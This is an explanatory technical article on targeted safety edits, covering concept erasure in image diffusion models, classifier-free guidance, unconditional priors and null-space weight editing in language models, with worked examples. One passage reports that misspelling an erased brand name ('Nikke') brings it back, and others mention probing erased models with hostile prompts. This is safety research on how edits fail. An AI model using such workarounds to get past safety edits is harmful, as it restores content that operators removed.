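# Separating a model's general prior from its conditional behaviour when making targeted safety edits

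## What a prior, a conditional response and a safety edit are

A safety edit is a targeted change to a trained model, meant to stop one kind of harmful or unwanted output, such as a real person's face, a false statement or instructions for something dangerous. Engineers change either the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs). Retraining a large model from scratch for every edit is rarely practical, so researchers look for small changes, but it is hard to keep even a small change from affecting other outputs.

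Image models trained on pictures from the web can draw copyrighted characters such as Snoopy, the cartoon beagle. He has become a standard test case for concept erasure, which means editing an image model so that it no longer generates a named object, person or style. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely studied open model, and then examined the effect on its images of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, a dog and a legislator. The other characters share a drawing style with Snoopy, the dog shares his species, and the legislator has almost nothing in common with him. A perfect edit would leave all five unchanged, so any change in them is collateral damage.

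A model's unconditional prior is what it tends to produce without a specific request, and its conditional behaviour is how the output changes when someone gives it a particular prompt or context. A safety edit should change the conditional behaviour for one group of prompts and leave the prior unchanged. Image models come first here because we can write both down exactly for them.

### From noise to picture

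Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, a computer takes a real picture, mixes in random noise, and trains a neural network to predict the noise. With $x_0$ for the clean picture and $\epsilon$ for the noise, the mixture at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 (almost all picture) to near 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ grows. The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. To make a new picture, the process runs backwards: start from pure noise, predict the noise in it, remove some of it, and repeat. A few dozen steps are enough. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this much cheaper by running it on a compressed version of the picture and decoding to pixels only at the end.

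The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Then, at many layers of the network, each location in the half-finished picture produces a query vector $Q$, and each token produces a key $K$ and a value $V$, through two weight matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

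where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax part scores how well each token's key matches the location's query, and the layer then mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. Roughly, keys settle where in the picture a word matters and values settle what it contributes. (The literature on editing weights uses the same two words more broadly: there a key is the input vector that any weight matrix receives and a value is the output vector it returns.)

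The text reaches the picture through these few matrices, so they are the obvious place to intervene. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) calls cross-attention an interpretable and modular entry point. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the matrices so that the vector for "Snoopy" produces roughly what the vector for "dog" used to produce. Upman and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and subtract a Snoopy component from the value vectors while the model runs.

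Flux, a newer image model, has no separate cross-attention layers, as Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EraseAnything++*. Text and picture pass through one shared attention operation, so a method that edits cross-attention matrices can't be applied directly. Flux also predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move from noise towards a picture, instead of the noise itself. The empty prompt can still be used, and *EraseAnything++* uses the velocity predicted for it when training an erasure.

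### The empty prompt and the guidance formula

An image model can also make a prediction without a prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to predict both with and without a condition, such as a prompt, by randomly replacing the condition with a "null" token during training. Later work typically replaces 5–20% of conditions, according to *Unconditional Priors Matter!* (Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In text-to-image models with a CLIP text encoder, the null token is the encoding of the empty string (*DiG-IN*, 2023).

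The empty prompt still has vectors, and they pass through the same $W_K$ and $W_V$ as the vectors for "Snoopy". An edit to those matrices can therefore change the empty-prompt prediction.

Classifier-free guidance is the standard way of combining the two predictions. In the form that Phunyaphibarn and colleagues use, each denoising step follows

$$\hat\epsilon = \underbrace{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)}_{\text{unconditional term}} + \;\gamma\,\underbrace{\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big]}_{\text{guidance term}}$$

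Here $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt, $\theta$ the weights and $\gamma$ the guidance scale. The unconditional term is the image model's prior in the sense defined above. The guidance term is the difference the prompt makes. At $\gamma=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $\gamma=1$ the formula reduces to the plain prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$, so their $w$ is $\gamma-1$.)

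The formula is meant to produce pictures with probability proportional to $p(x)\,p(c|x)^{\gamma}$, which is how plausible a picture is in general multiplied by how well it fits the prompt, with the fit raised to the power $\gamma$. Ho and Salimans warn that this expression inspired the formula but is not mathematically equivalent to it, because the difference between two network outputs need not correspond to any real classifier.

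Hong, Lee and Woo (2023) observe in *All but One* that the same weights $\theta$ produce both the conditional and unconditional predictions, so changing the guidance term for Snoopy can also change the unconditional term and affect the rest of the model. They therefore penalise any change to the unconditional term during the edit.

A small drift in the empty-prompt prediction can do more harm than its size suggests, because guidance amplifies it. Li and colleagues and Upman and colleagues both use a guidance scale of 7.5, at which the formula becomes $7.5\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-6.5\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$. Suppose an edit shifts the empty-prompt prediction by a small amount $\delta$ and leaves the plain prediction for "a legislator" unchanged. The guided prediction for "a legislator" then moves by $-6.5\,\delta$, as do the guided predictions for all other prompts. If both predictions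 shift by $\delta$, the guidance term doesn't change and the guided prediction moves only by $\delta$. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues found this kind of damage in fine-tuned models (models trained further on a narrower task). The unprompted pictures got much worse, and the poor unconditional predictions made the prompted pictures worse too.

### Measuring change in pictures

The image studies repeatedly use two metrics. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how different two sets of images are by passing both through an image-recognition network and comparing the means and spreads of the resulting features. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text by comparing the vectors that the CLIP model assigns to each.

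Erasure studies usually compute FID between the pictures a model makes before and after the edit, so zero means no change. After a good erasure, the CLIP score should fall for the target, while FID stays near zero for everything else. When Li and colleagues erased Snoopy, his CLIP score fell from 28.51 to 23.50, and FID was 23.41 for Mickey Mouse and 16.81 for Pikachu. They also ran an older method, MACE, which lowered Snoopy's score further, to 20.90, but with an FID of 105.97 for Mickey. Upman and colleagues report a CLIP score of 19.42 for Snoopy, with an FID of 4.43 for Mickey, 1.95 for the dog and 5.32 for the legislator, so even the legislator's FID was above zero. The two groups used different sampling settings, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

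Both scores are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues argue that a lower CLIP score for the target is not always better, because once the character is gone, further falls tend to come at the expense of other pictures. FID compares whole sets of pictures rather than each picture with its earlier version, so it can be low even when many individual pictures have changed. It also measures difference without showing whether the pictures are worse. In Li and colleagues' results for 1,000 everyday captions from the MS-COCO collection, the CLIP score barely moved after the Snoopy edit (26.53 to 26.48), yet FID was 19.95. The pictures had changed but fitted their captions about as well as before. A user may not mind such changes, but Hong and colleagues treat the original model as the reference and count any unintended deviation from it, for the same random starting noise, as a loss.

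### Language models have no single empty prompt

A language model predicts the next token from the text so far. In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied the guidance formula to language models by predicting each token with and without the prompt, then amplifying the difference. This required no special training, because a language model can always continue a text without its beginning. The method improved scores on most of the benchmarks they tried.

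So a language model does have unconditional predictions, but ordinary text generation does not use them. It samples directly from the prediction given the full context. The calculation has no second term through which a drift at the empty prompt would spread into every answer, so in practice no single empty-prompt prediction plays the role it plays in an image model. The two cases are analogous, but a result about one does not transfer to the other without separate evidence.

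It is also unclear which input should count as empty. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) proposes a text generation method that needs a reference prior, compares six ways of building one, and finds that none is best across tasks. The neutral prompt "Answer:" gave more correct answers to school mathematics problems than the default, a bare start-of-text marker, but made ordinary prose considerably worse. Studies of unprompted text usually do what *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) does, which is to give an empty string to models without chat training and an instruction such as "Generate a text" to chat-trained models.

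*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) is the largest study of such a default among these works. Kwon and Zou gave 16 models short openings without a topic ("Actually," or a lone punctuation mark) and collected 256,000 samples. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time, while Meta's Llama models tended towards literature. The default that is measured depends a good deal on the prompt format. These tendencies appeared only because Kwon and Zou removed the chat template, the standard wrapping that marks whose turn it is to speak. With the template in place, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted.

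The word "prior" can also have a much narrower meaning. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses it for how often each token appears in the training text, and reports that these frequencies are encoded along a single direction in the model's output matrix. The models rely on them when the context is vague and less as it becomes informative. An edit could leave these frequencies intact and still change what a model writes about.

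Studies of edited language models therefore use stand-ins for the prior. They check how the model behaves on general text such as encyclopedia articles, or how it scores on benchmarks unrelated to the edit, or how far it has moved from the model before the edit. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. It is easy to compare across studies, but it is coarse: a model can lose some answers and gain others without any change in the total. Distance from the old model is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With $P$ for the old model's next-token probabilities and $Q$ for the new one's,

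$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

which is zero only if the two agree on every token $w$. Averaged over many positions in ordinary text, it picks up shifts too slight to flip any benchmark answer. It covers only the text that someone chose to run, though.

### Three meanings of a fixed prior

With this in hand, the claim that an edit "leaves the prior fixed" turns out to have at least three meanings.

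1. The model gives the same output for an empty prompt.
2. The model gives the same output for unrelated prompts.
3. The model keeps the same underlying knowledge, meaning what it could still produce under some prompt or after some further training.

Researchers use "prior" inconsistently. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues use "unconditional prior" to refer to the empty-prompt case. By contrast, "prior preservation" in Li and colleagues' work means that pictures of everything except the target stay the same, which is a claim about unrelated prompts.

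An edit can satisfy one of these and fail another. The clearest measurement comes from Li and colleagues, who erased Van Gogh's style and added the parts of their method one at a time. They started with a null-space projection, which confines the weight change to directions that do not affect a list of retained concepts. This gave an average FID of 50.43 for four other artists' styles. Adding a constraint that forced the edited matrices to return their old output for the empty prompt and the start-of-text marker lowered FID only to 48.17. Choosing and extending the list of retained concepts more carefully lowered it to 29.35. The test does not show how far the empty-prompt output had drifted before the constraint was added, so perhaps there was little to correct. But other artists' styles had clearly changed even with the response to the empty prompt held fixed.

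The reverse failure is harder to produce in an image model, because guidance uses the empty-prompt prediction in generating every prompted picture. A language model's default topics, however, could shift from programming to scripture while its answers to a set of test questions stayed the same.

A model's knowledge is distinct from both kinds of output. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of Kwon and Zou's samples, yet they note that its scores on legal benchmarks are not necessarily worse than those of other models. The topics a model writes about by default are therefore a poor guide to what it can do. Fan and colleagues show the same gap after an erasure. Blanking out the attention paid to the word "Nike" in Flux removed the brand from the picture, but misspelling it as "Nikke" brought the brand back. In that case the edit made the model avoid the concept without removing its ability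 to produce it. This also makes the third meaning awkward as a goal. People want an edit to leave unrelated knowledge intact, but many of them want knowledge of the target removed, so an edit that preserved all of a model's knowledge would fail them.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different meanings. A mathematical proof about a weight change covers only the inputs it lists, which may not include the empty prompt. FID tables and benchmark scores test unrelated prompts, but only the ones in the sample. Neither shows what a model could still produce, which is the third meaning. Finding that out takes a deliberate search, using odd spellings, hostile prompts or further training.

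## The mathematics of an edit that leaves chosen inputs unchanged

Linear algebra provides the strongest guarantee in this field. An engineer can edit a single weight matrix so that its output changes for a target input and provably stays the same for a chosen list of other inputs. The proof takes three lines, but it guarantees less than it seems to, because it covers only that matrix's outputs for the listed inputs.

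### A weight matrix as a store of keys and values

A weight matrix $W$ turns a key $k$ into a value $v = Wk$. In the cross-attention layers of an image model, the key is a text vector such as the one for "Snoopy". In a language model, researchers usually edit the second matrix of a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) gives the example of a key that encodes "The latest Olympic Game was held in" and a value that encodes "Paris".

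An edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the target keys and the columns of $V_1$ the values they should produce from now on. In an image model the new value can be another concept's output, such as the one for "dog". A language model has no such ready-made vector, so editors usually search by gradient descent for a value that makes the new answer likely. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the retained keys, with present outputs $V_0 = WK_0$. The ideal edit meets two demands:

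$$(W+\Delta)K_1 = V_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta K_0 = 0.$$

### Weighing one error against the other

The older approach gives each demand a price and minimises the total:

$$\min_\Delta\;\; \alpha\,\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|\Delta K_0\|^2 .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the targets, the second is the error on the retained inputs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each one counts. Write $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the change that the targets need. Setting the derivative to zero gives

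$$\alpha(\Delta K_1 - R)K_1^\top + \beta\,\Delta K_0K_0^\top = 0,$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta = \alpha RK_1^\top\big(\alpha K_1K_1^\top + \beta K_0K_0^\top\big)^{-1}.$$

This is the weighted least-squares edit. UCE, a method for erasing concepts from image models, and MEMIT, a method for editing facts in language models, both have this form. The inverse does not always exist, so engineers add a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, inside the brackets, as Li and colleagues note for UCE. This is equivalent to adding a third penalty, $\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$, on the size of the edit, which statisticians call a ridge term.

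The formula depends on the retained inputs only through $K_0K_0^\top$, known as their uncentred covariance. This is a square matrix whose side is the length of a key, however many inputs are retained, which matters because there are usually many. Fang and colleagues describe a typical $K_0$ as built from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia.

### Projecting the edit onto the null space

The alternative is to make the edit act only on directions orthogonal to every retained key. Such a direction $u$ satisfies $K_0^\top u = 0$ and is said to lie in the null space of the retained keys. The edit then has no effect on the output for any retained key.

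To find these directions, decompose the covariance as $K_0K_0^\top = U\Lambda U^\top$. The columns of $U$ are directions at right angles to each other, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds an eigenvalue for each. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the eigenvalue is

$$u^\top K_0K_0^\top u = \|K_0^\top u\|^2,$$

which adds up the squared components of all the retained keys along $u$. It is zero only if no retained key has any component in that direction. Collect the zero-eigenvalue directions as the columns of $\hat U$, and form the projector $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$. Multiplying a vector by $P$ keeps the part that lies in the null space and deletes the rest.

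The model then receives $\Delta P$ in place of $\Delta$. Every column of $\hat U$ is at right angles to every retained key, so $\hat U^\top K_0 = 0$, and therefore

$$\Delta P K_0 = \Delta\,\hat U\,(\hat U^\top K_0) = 0, \qquad (W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0 .$$

The argument works for any $\Delta$ at all. The engineer can drop the retained error from the objective and choose $\Delta$ for the target alone. Fang and colleagues, leaving aside a term that protects earlier edits, minimise $\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2$, which gives

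$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\big(K_1K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}.$$

The guarantee also survives repetition: if each of a thousand edits contributes exactly nothing to the retained outputs, so does their sum.

The idea comes from continual learning, the problem of training one network on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, recorded the inputs that each layer received on earlier tasks and projected every later training step onto the null space of those inputs. They proved that a projected step never points against the original step, but it can shrink to zero, and then the network learns nothing new. Fang and colleagues adapted the method to facts in language models, and Li and colleagues adapted it to concepts in image models.

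### A worked example with three weights

As an example, the matrix $W = (1, 2, 3)$ has one row, so every output is a single number. The retained keys are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, with outputs 1 and 2. The target key is $k = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Its output is $0.6 + 2.4 = 3$, and the edit should bring it to 0, so $R = -3$.

With no concern for the retained keys, the smallest edit that works lies along the target key:

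$$\Delta = \frac{R\,k^\top}{k^\top k} = -3\,(0.6, 0, 0.8) = (-1.8,\; 0,\; -2.4).$$

It moves the first retained output from 1 to $-0.8$.

For the null-space edit, the covariance of the retained keys is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0. Only the third direction has eigenvalue zero, so $P$ keeps the third coordinate and deletes the other two. The smallest edit of this kind (leaving out the ridge term) is

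$$\Delta P = \frac{R\,k^\top P}{k^\top P k} = \frac{-3\,(0, 0, 0.8)}{0.64} = (0,\; 0,\; -3.75).$$

The target's output falls by $3.75 \times 0.8 = 3$, as required, and neither retained output changes. The table adds three keys that are neither targeted nor retained.

| Key | Role | Before | Smallest edit | Null-space edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | target | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | retained | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
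| (0, 1, 0) | retained | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | unlisted mixture of the retained keys | 2.2 | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | unlisted neighbour of the target | 2.6 | −0.28 | 0.35 |
| (0, 0, 1) | unlisted, far from the retained keys | 3 | 0.6 | −0.75 |

If an edit leaves the outputs for two keys unchanged, it also leaves the output for any weighted sum of them unchanged, even if nobody listed that sum among the keys to retain. The guarantee therefore covers the whole span of the retained keys, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

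The protection does not extend to the neighbour, whose output falls from 2.6 to 0.35. The null-space edit still changes it slightly less than the smallest edit does. In the last row, however, the key $(0,0,1)$ lies entirely in the free direction, and the null-space edit changes its output by 3.75, compared with 2.4 for the smallest edit. Projection confines the edit to the remaining directions, so unlisted inputs in those directions can change more than they would have without any protection.

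The null-space edit gets longer relative to the smallest edit as the target key approaches the span of the retained keys. The smallest edit has length $|R|/\|k\|$, while the null-space edit has length $|R|/\|Pk\|$, because only the part of the target key outside that span can contribute to the change in output. In the example the lengths are 3 and 3.75. If only a tenth of the target key's length lay outside the span, the null-space edit would have to be ten times as long as the smallest one. If none did, no edit would be possible, because the target's output would be a fixed weighted sum of outputs that must stay unchanged.

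In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the misspelling "Nikke" brought back an erased brand. It reaches the matrix as a different key from "Nike", and the edit guarantees nothing about its output. If an odd phrasing of a forbidden concept fell inside the retained span, the edit would provably leave its output unchanged.

### The room for edits runs out

Adding the damaged neighbour to the list would protect it but rule out every edit. The vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0.8,0,0.6)$ together span all three dimensions, so no direction is left for an edit to use.

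In general, if keys have $d$ entries,

$$\text{dimensions free for edits} = d - \text{rank}(K_0),$$

where the rank is the number of independent directions among the retained keys. A further retained key costs one dimension unless it is already a mixture of the others. Li and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma: a short list leaves much of the model unprotected, and a long one leaves no exact null space to work in. Their text vectors in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 768 entries, and their unfiltered list of fictional characters has 1,352 names. They therefore prune the list, dropping the concepts that the edit would hardly affect anyway.

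Language models have longer keys, but their lists of retained keys are far longer still. In GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, keys have 6,400 entries, so 6,400 independent retained keys span the whole space, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out. MEMIT's covariance is computed over 44 million tokens, according to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025). In both works, full rank is useful because it makes the inverse in the least-squares formula exist. It is a problem for projection, because a full-rank covariance has no zero eigenvalues. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) state in *BetaEdit* that the true null space typically contains only the zero vector.

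A large sample of ordinary text, the usual stand-in for a language model's prior, produces inputs that span the layer's input space, so only a zero edit would preserve the layer's output exactly on the whole sample. An image model's empty prompt is easier to preserve because it supplies a fixed set of text vectors. An engineer can add these to the list of inputs to preserve, which reduces the dimensions available for the edit by a fixed number.

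A set of preserved inputs can have full rank without being representative. *Moir* (2026) reports severe loss of specialised knowledge after sequential editing of OLMo-2, an open language model, whichever preservation method was used. It attributes this to estimating the covariance from a narrow sample of factual text, which covers the directions used for recalling facts but leaves the directions that specialised domains need unconstrained. This is compatible with the covariance having full rank, because a direction that factual text barely uses has a tiny but nonzero eigenvalue. A method that weights directions by their eigenvalues, or ignores the small ones, gives such a direction almost no protection.

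### Treating small eigenvalues as zero

Eigenvalues are hardly ever exactly zero, so every practical method treats those below a chosen cut-off as zero. Adding a third retained key, $(0,0,0.1)$, with output 0.3, to the worked example gives the covariance diagonal entries 1, 1 and 0.01. All are positive, so no exact null space remains. With the cut-off of 0.02 that Liu and colleagues use, the third direction still counts as free. The projector and the edit are therefore the same as before, and the new key's output changes by $-3.75 \times 0.1 = -0.375$, from 0.3 to $-0.075$. This unintended change to a retained key's output is leakage.

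The total leakage has a simple ceiling. If $\tau$ is the cut-off and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the directions $u_i$ that the projector keeps,

$$\|\Delta P K_0\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\|\Delta P u_i\|^2 \;\le\; \tau\,\|\Delta P\|^2 .$$

In the example, the left side is $0.01 \times 3.75^2 \approx 0.141$, which is $0.375^2$. So the cut-off replaces "no change" with "a change no larger than the square root of $\tau$ times the size of the edit". This bound can be good if edits are small. But it limits the total over the list without protecting any particular key, so a short key can lose all its protection while the total stays low. The bound also grows with the cumulative edit. Liu and colleagues measured leakage that rose steadily over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3.

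The cut-off has no agreed value. Fang and colleagues report using $10^{-2}$, and *EvoEdit* (2025) suggests the same value. Li and colleagues use $10^{-1}$ when erasing a few concepts and $10^{-4}$ when erasing many. With $10^{-4}$ in the worked example, the third direction would count as used, so nothing would leak, but no edit would be possible.

A fixed cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, because eigenvalues change when keys are repeated or rescaled. If the list contained $(0,0,0.1)$ three times instead of once, the eigenvalue would be 0.03, and the edit could no longer use that direction even though the list held no new key. Doubling the length of every key would quadruple every eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues instead set the cut-off at a multiple $a$ of the smallest eigenvalue. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026), a continual-learning method, ties it to the overall size of the inputs.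 Both make the choice of directions independent of units, but neither makes the discarded eigenvalues zero.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of loosening the cut-off. They trained an image classifier on a sequence of tasks, raised $a$ from 10 to 50, and measured the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the drop grew from 1.6 to 2.98 percentage points, but average accuracy over all tasks rose from 73.77% to 75.03% because the network had more room to learn. On TinyImageNet split into 25 tasks, the drop grew from 6.05 to 11.57 points, and average accuracy was slightly lower at $a = 50$ than at $a = 10$. Earlier tasks lost some accuracy even at the strictest setting. In a pretrained classifier, the discarded directions accounted for less than 5% of the summed eigenvalues in every layer, which the researchers considered negligible.

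### From one layer to the whole model

So far the guarantee covers a single matrix, but Wang and colleagues proved that it extends to a whole network. The first layer receives the data itself, which no edit can change. If the edit leaves that layer's output for the data unchanged, the second layer receives the same keys as before. A projector built from those keys therefore remains valid for the second layer, whose output is also unchanged, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Engineers can thus edit several layers at once without changing the final output for the retained inputs.

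Each step of the argument requires the previous step to hold exactly. For an unlisted input, the first edited layer outputs a different value than it did before the edit, so the next layer receives a key it may never have received before. The protection in that layer covers only the old keys. Later layers may damp the disturbance or amplify it, and the proof rules out neither. With a cut-off, the retained inputs have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the leak at one layer shifts their keys at the next.

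In a language model, the inputs for which the edited layer's output must stay the same are tokens in context. Attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones, so the edit leaves a passage unaffected only if it preserves the layer's output for every token that later layers use. The same fact in a different sentence produces somewhat different keys. Preserving the keys for a list of 100,000 facts therefore protects the particular wordings in the list, plus any other inputs whose keys lie in their span.

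Image models come closer to the ideal case. Edits to cross-attention do not change the text encoder, so a prompt supplies the same text vectors to every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. If the edited matrices return their old outputs for every vector in both the prompt and the empty prompt, then both terms of the guidance formula are unchanged, and the same starting noise produces the same picture. Both conditions are generally necessary. If the edit does not preserve the outputs for the empty prompt, the drift that guidance amplifies returns.

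Li and colleagues represent each retained concept by one vector, but a full prompt has one for every token. This difference, or their cut-off, may explain why their pictures of Mickey Mouse changed after the Snoopy edit, even though in theory the edit does no damage to retained concepts.

### Projection compared with a penalty

The weighted least-squares edit permits damage by design, because it puts only a finite penalty on retained error. The edit allows that error whenever the improvement on the target outweighs the penalty. Li and colleagues argue that an edit with such a penalty must always do some damage, and they offer a proof that the retained error in UCE has a lower bound above zero.

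The bound holds less widely than that, in part because it assumes a ridge term. In the worked example, with the original two retained keys and no ridge term, the least-squares edit is exactly $(0,0,-3.75)$ for any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and it has no error of either kind. Even with a ridge term, the damage is zero if the target key is orthogonal to all the retained keys, which the stated assumptions allow. Text vectors for related concepts are rarely orthogonal, so some damage is normal, but it comes from the ridge term and the overlap between keys, not from the use of a penalty as such.

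With a ridge term, the two methods give different results. In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a penalty of $\beta = 1$ brings the target from 3 to 0.39 and moves the first retained output from 1 to 0.79. Raising $\beta$ to 10 leaves the target at 0.40 and the retained output at 0.98. Projection with the same ridge term leaves the target at 0.41 and the retained output at exactly 1. A heavy penalty therefore approximates projection, and in this case exact preservation barely weakens the edit. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) notes more generally that a penalty becomes a hard constraint as its weight goes to infinity, and proposes an editing method that treats both the edit and the preservation as soft constraints.

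Once the retained keys fill the space, neither method can satisfy both demands. In the example with $(0,0,0.1)$ on the list and no ridge term, a penalty of $\beta = 1$ brings the target down to 0.05 but moves the short key's output by 0.37, almost as much as projection with a cut-off did. At $\beta = 100$, the short key's output moves by only 0.15, but the target remains at 1.83. A penalty lets the engineer choose a point along this trade-off, while a cut-off is cruder because it treats each direction as either wholly protected or wholly free. Liu and colleagues combine the two by keeping the projector and putting the penalty on retained error back into the objective, to restrain the edit in directions that were only approximately free.

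How much the projector contributes in practice is disputed. *FisherEdit* (2026) examines the default projector of Fang and colleagues' method and concludes that it adds little to preservation, and that much of the method's robustness comes from the ridge term, which keeps each update small. This would be expected if most eigenvalues fell below the cut-off, since $P$ would then be close to the identity matrix and would delete almost nothing. A stricter projector improved locality but made the edits less successful. *FisherEdit* explains that the deleted directions were used for retained knowledge but were also needed to store the new facts. Its proposed method penalises changes to individual weights, according to how sensitive the model's general behaviour is to each, instead of deleting whole directions.

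*CrispEdit* (2026) constrains the model's loss over a set of reference examples, whereas the null-space method fixes a layer's output for every retained key. The loss constraint rules out fewer edits, because many changes to a layer's output do not affect the model's final prediction. The method searches for directions in which the loss is nearly flat, which leaves room for edits even when the retained keys span the whole space. The assurance is weaker, however, because the average loss can stay level while individual answers change.

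## Image-model experiments that train the conditional and unconditional predictions separately

Null-space edits protect a list of inputs to a weight matrix. Image models also allow a more direct approach, because they output their unconditional prior when given an empty prompt. Researchers can train the network by gradient descent, with one loss to change the target prediction and another to keep the empty-prompt prediction the same. *All but One*, by Hong and colleagues, is the most direct attempt at this.

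### Why the two predictions interfere

One network produces both predictions, and only the text vectors differ. Suppose a training step brings the prediction for "Snoopy" closer to some target. Let $r$ be the remaining error, and let $J_c$ and $J_\varnothing$ be the derivatives of the Snoopy prediction and the empty-prompt prediction with respect to the weights. A gradient step of size $s$ changes the weights by $-sJ_c^\top r$, so the empty-prompt prediction moves by about

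$$\Delta\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\approx -s\,J_\varnothing J_c^\top r .$$

Interference between the two predictions is zero only in special cases, for example if the weights that matter for one have no effect on the other. Some interference is normal because both predictions start from the same noisy picture and pass through the same layers.

Guidance then combines the two errors. If an edit shifts the prediction for a prompt by $e_c$ and the empty-prompt prediction by $e_\varnothing$, the guidance formula gives a total shift of

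$$e_\varnothing+\gamma\,(e_c-e_\varnothing)=\gamma\,e_c-(\gamma-1)\,e_\varnothing .$$

At a scale of 7.5, the empty-prompt error thus counts $-6.5$ times and the prompted error $7.5$ times.

Keeping the empty-prompt prediction fixed therefore has a cost that is easy to miss. If an edit has moved "a legislator" and the empty prompt by the same $e$, restoring only the empty prompt increases the guided error from $e$ to $7.5e$. (All of this describes a single denoising step. Each later step starts from the altered picture, so the errors can build up or fade.)

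### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which later studies use as a standard baseline. It needs only the name of the concept, and no pictures. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model, whose predictions are written $\epsilon^*$ here, and trains a second copy. At each step the copy in training partly generates a picture of the concept. The frozen model then predicts the noise in that picture with and without the prompt, and the two predictions define the training target:

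$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon^*(x_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(x_t,c)-\epsilon^*(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the old guidance term, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. With $\eta=1$, the target reverses the prompt's effect. If training reached this target and left the empty-prompt prediction unchanged, the prompt "Snoopy" at a guidance scale of 7.5 would push a picture away from Snoopy exactly as strongly as it used to push it towards him.

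The loss doesn't hold the empty-prompt prediction fixed, so that prediction can change as training updates the shared weights. The derivation starts from a new overall distribution, $P_\theta(x)\propto P^*(x)/P^*(c|x)^\eta$, in which pictures of the concept become less likely even without a prompt, but the training rule applies the resulting formula only to the prediction for the prompt $c$.

Gandikota and colleagues tested two variants with this same target. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the other layers of the denoising network. The "u" stands for "unconditional" and refers to the layers, but ESD-u also trains the conditional prediction for the named concept. ESD-x doesn't isolate the conditional prediction either, because cross-attention also processes the empty prompt's vectors.

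"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" chooses between its variants according to how far the erasure should reach. ESD-x edits the cross-attention layers, which respond to particular words in the prompt. ESD-u edits the other layers, including self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to each other and helps to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". For artistic styles, the paper prefers ESD-x, which removed Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him and mostly left other artists' styles alone. ESD-u removed aspects of his style from many other artists' pictures.

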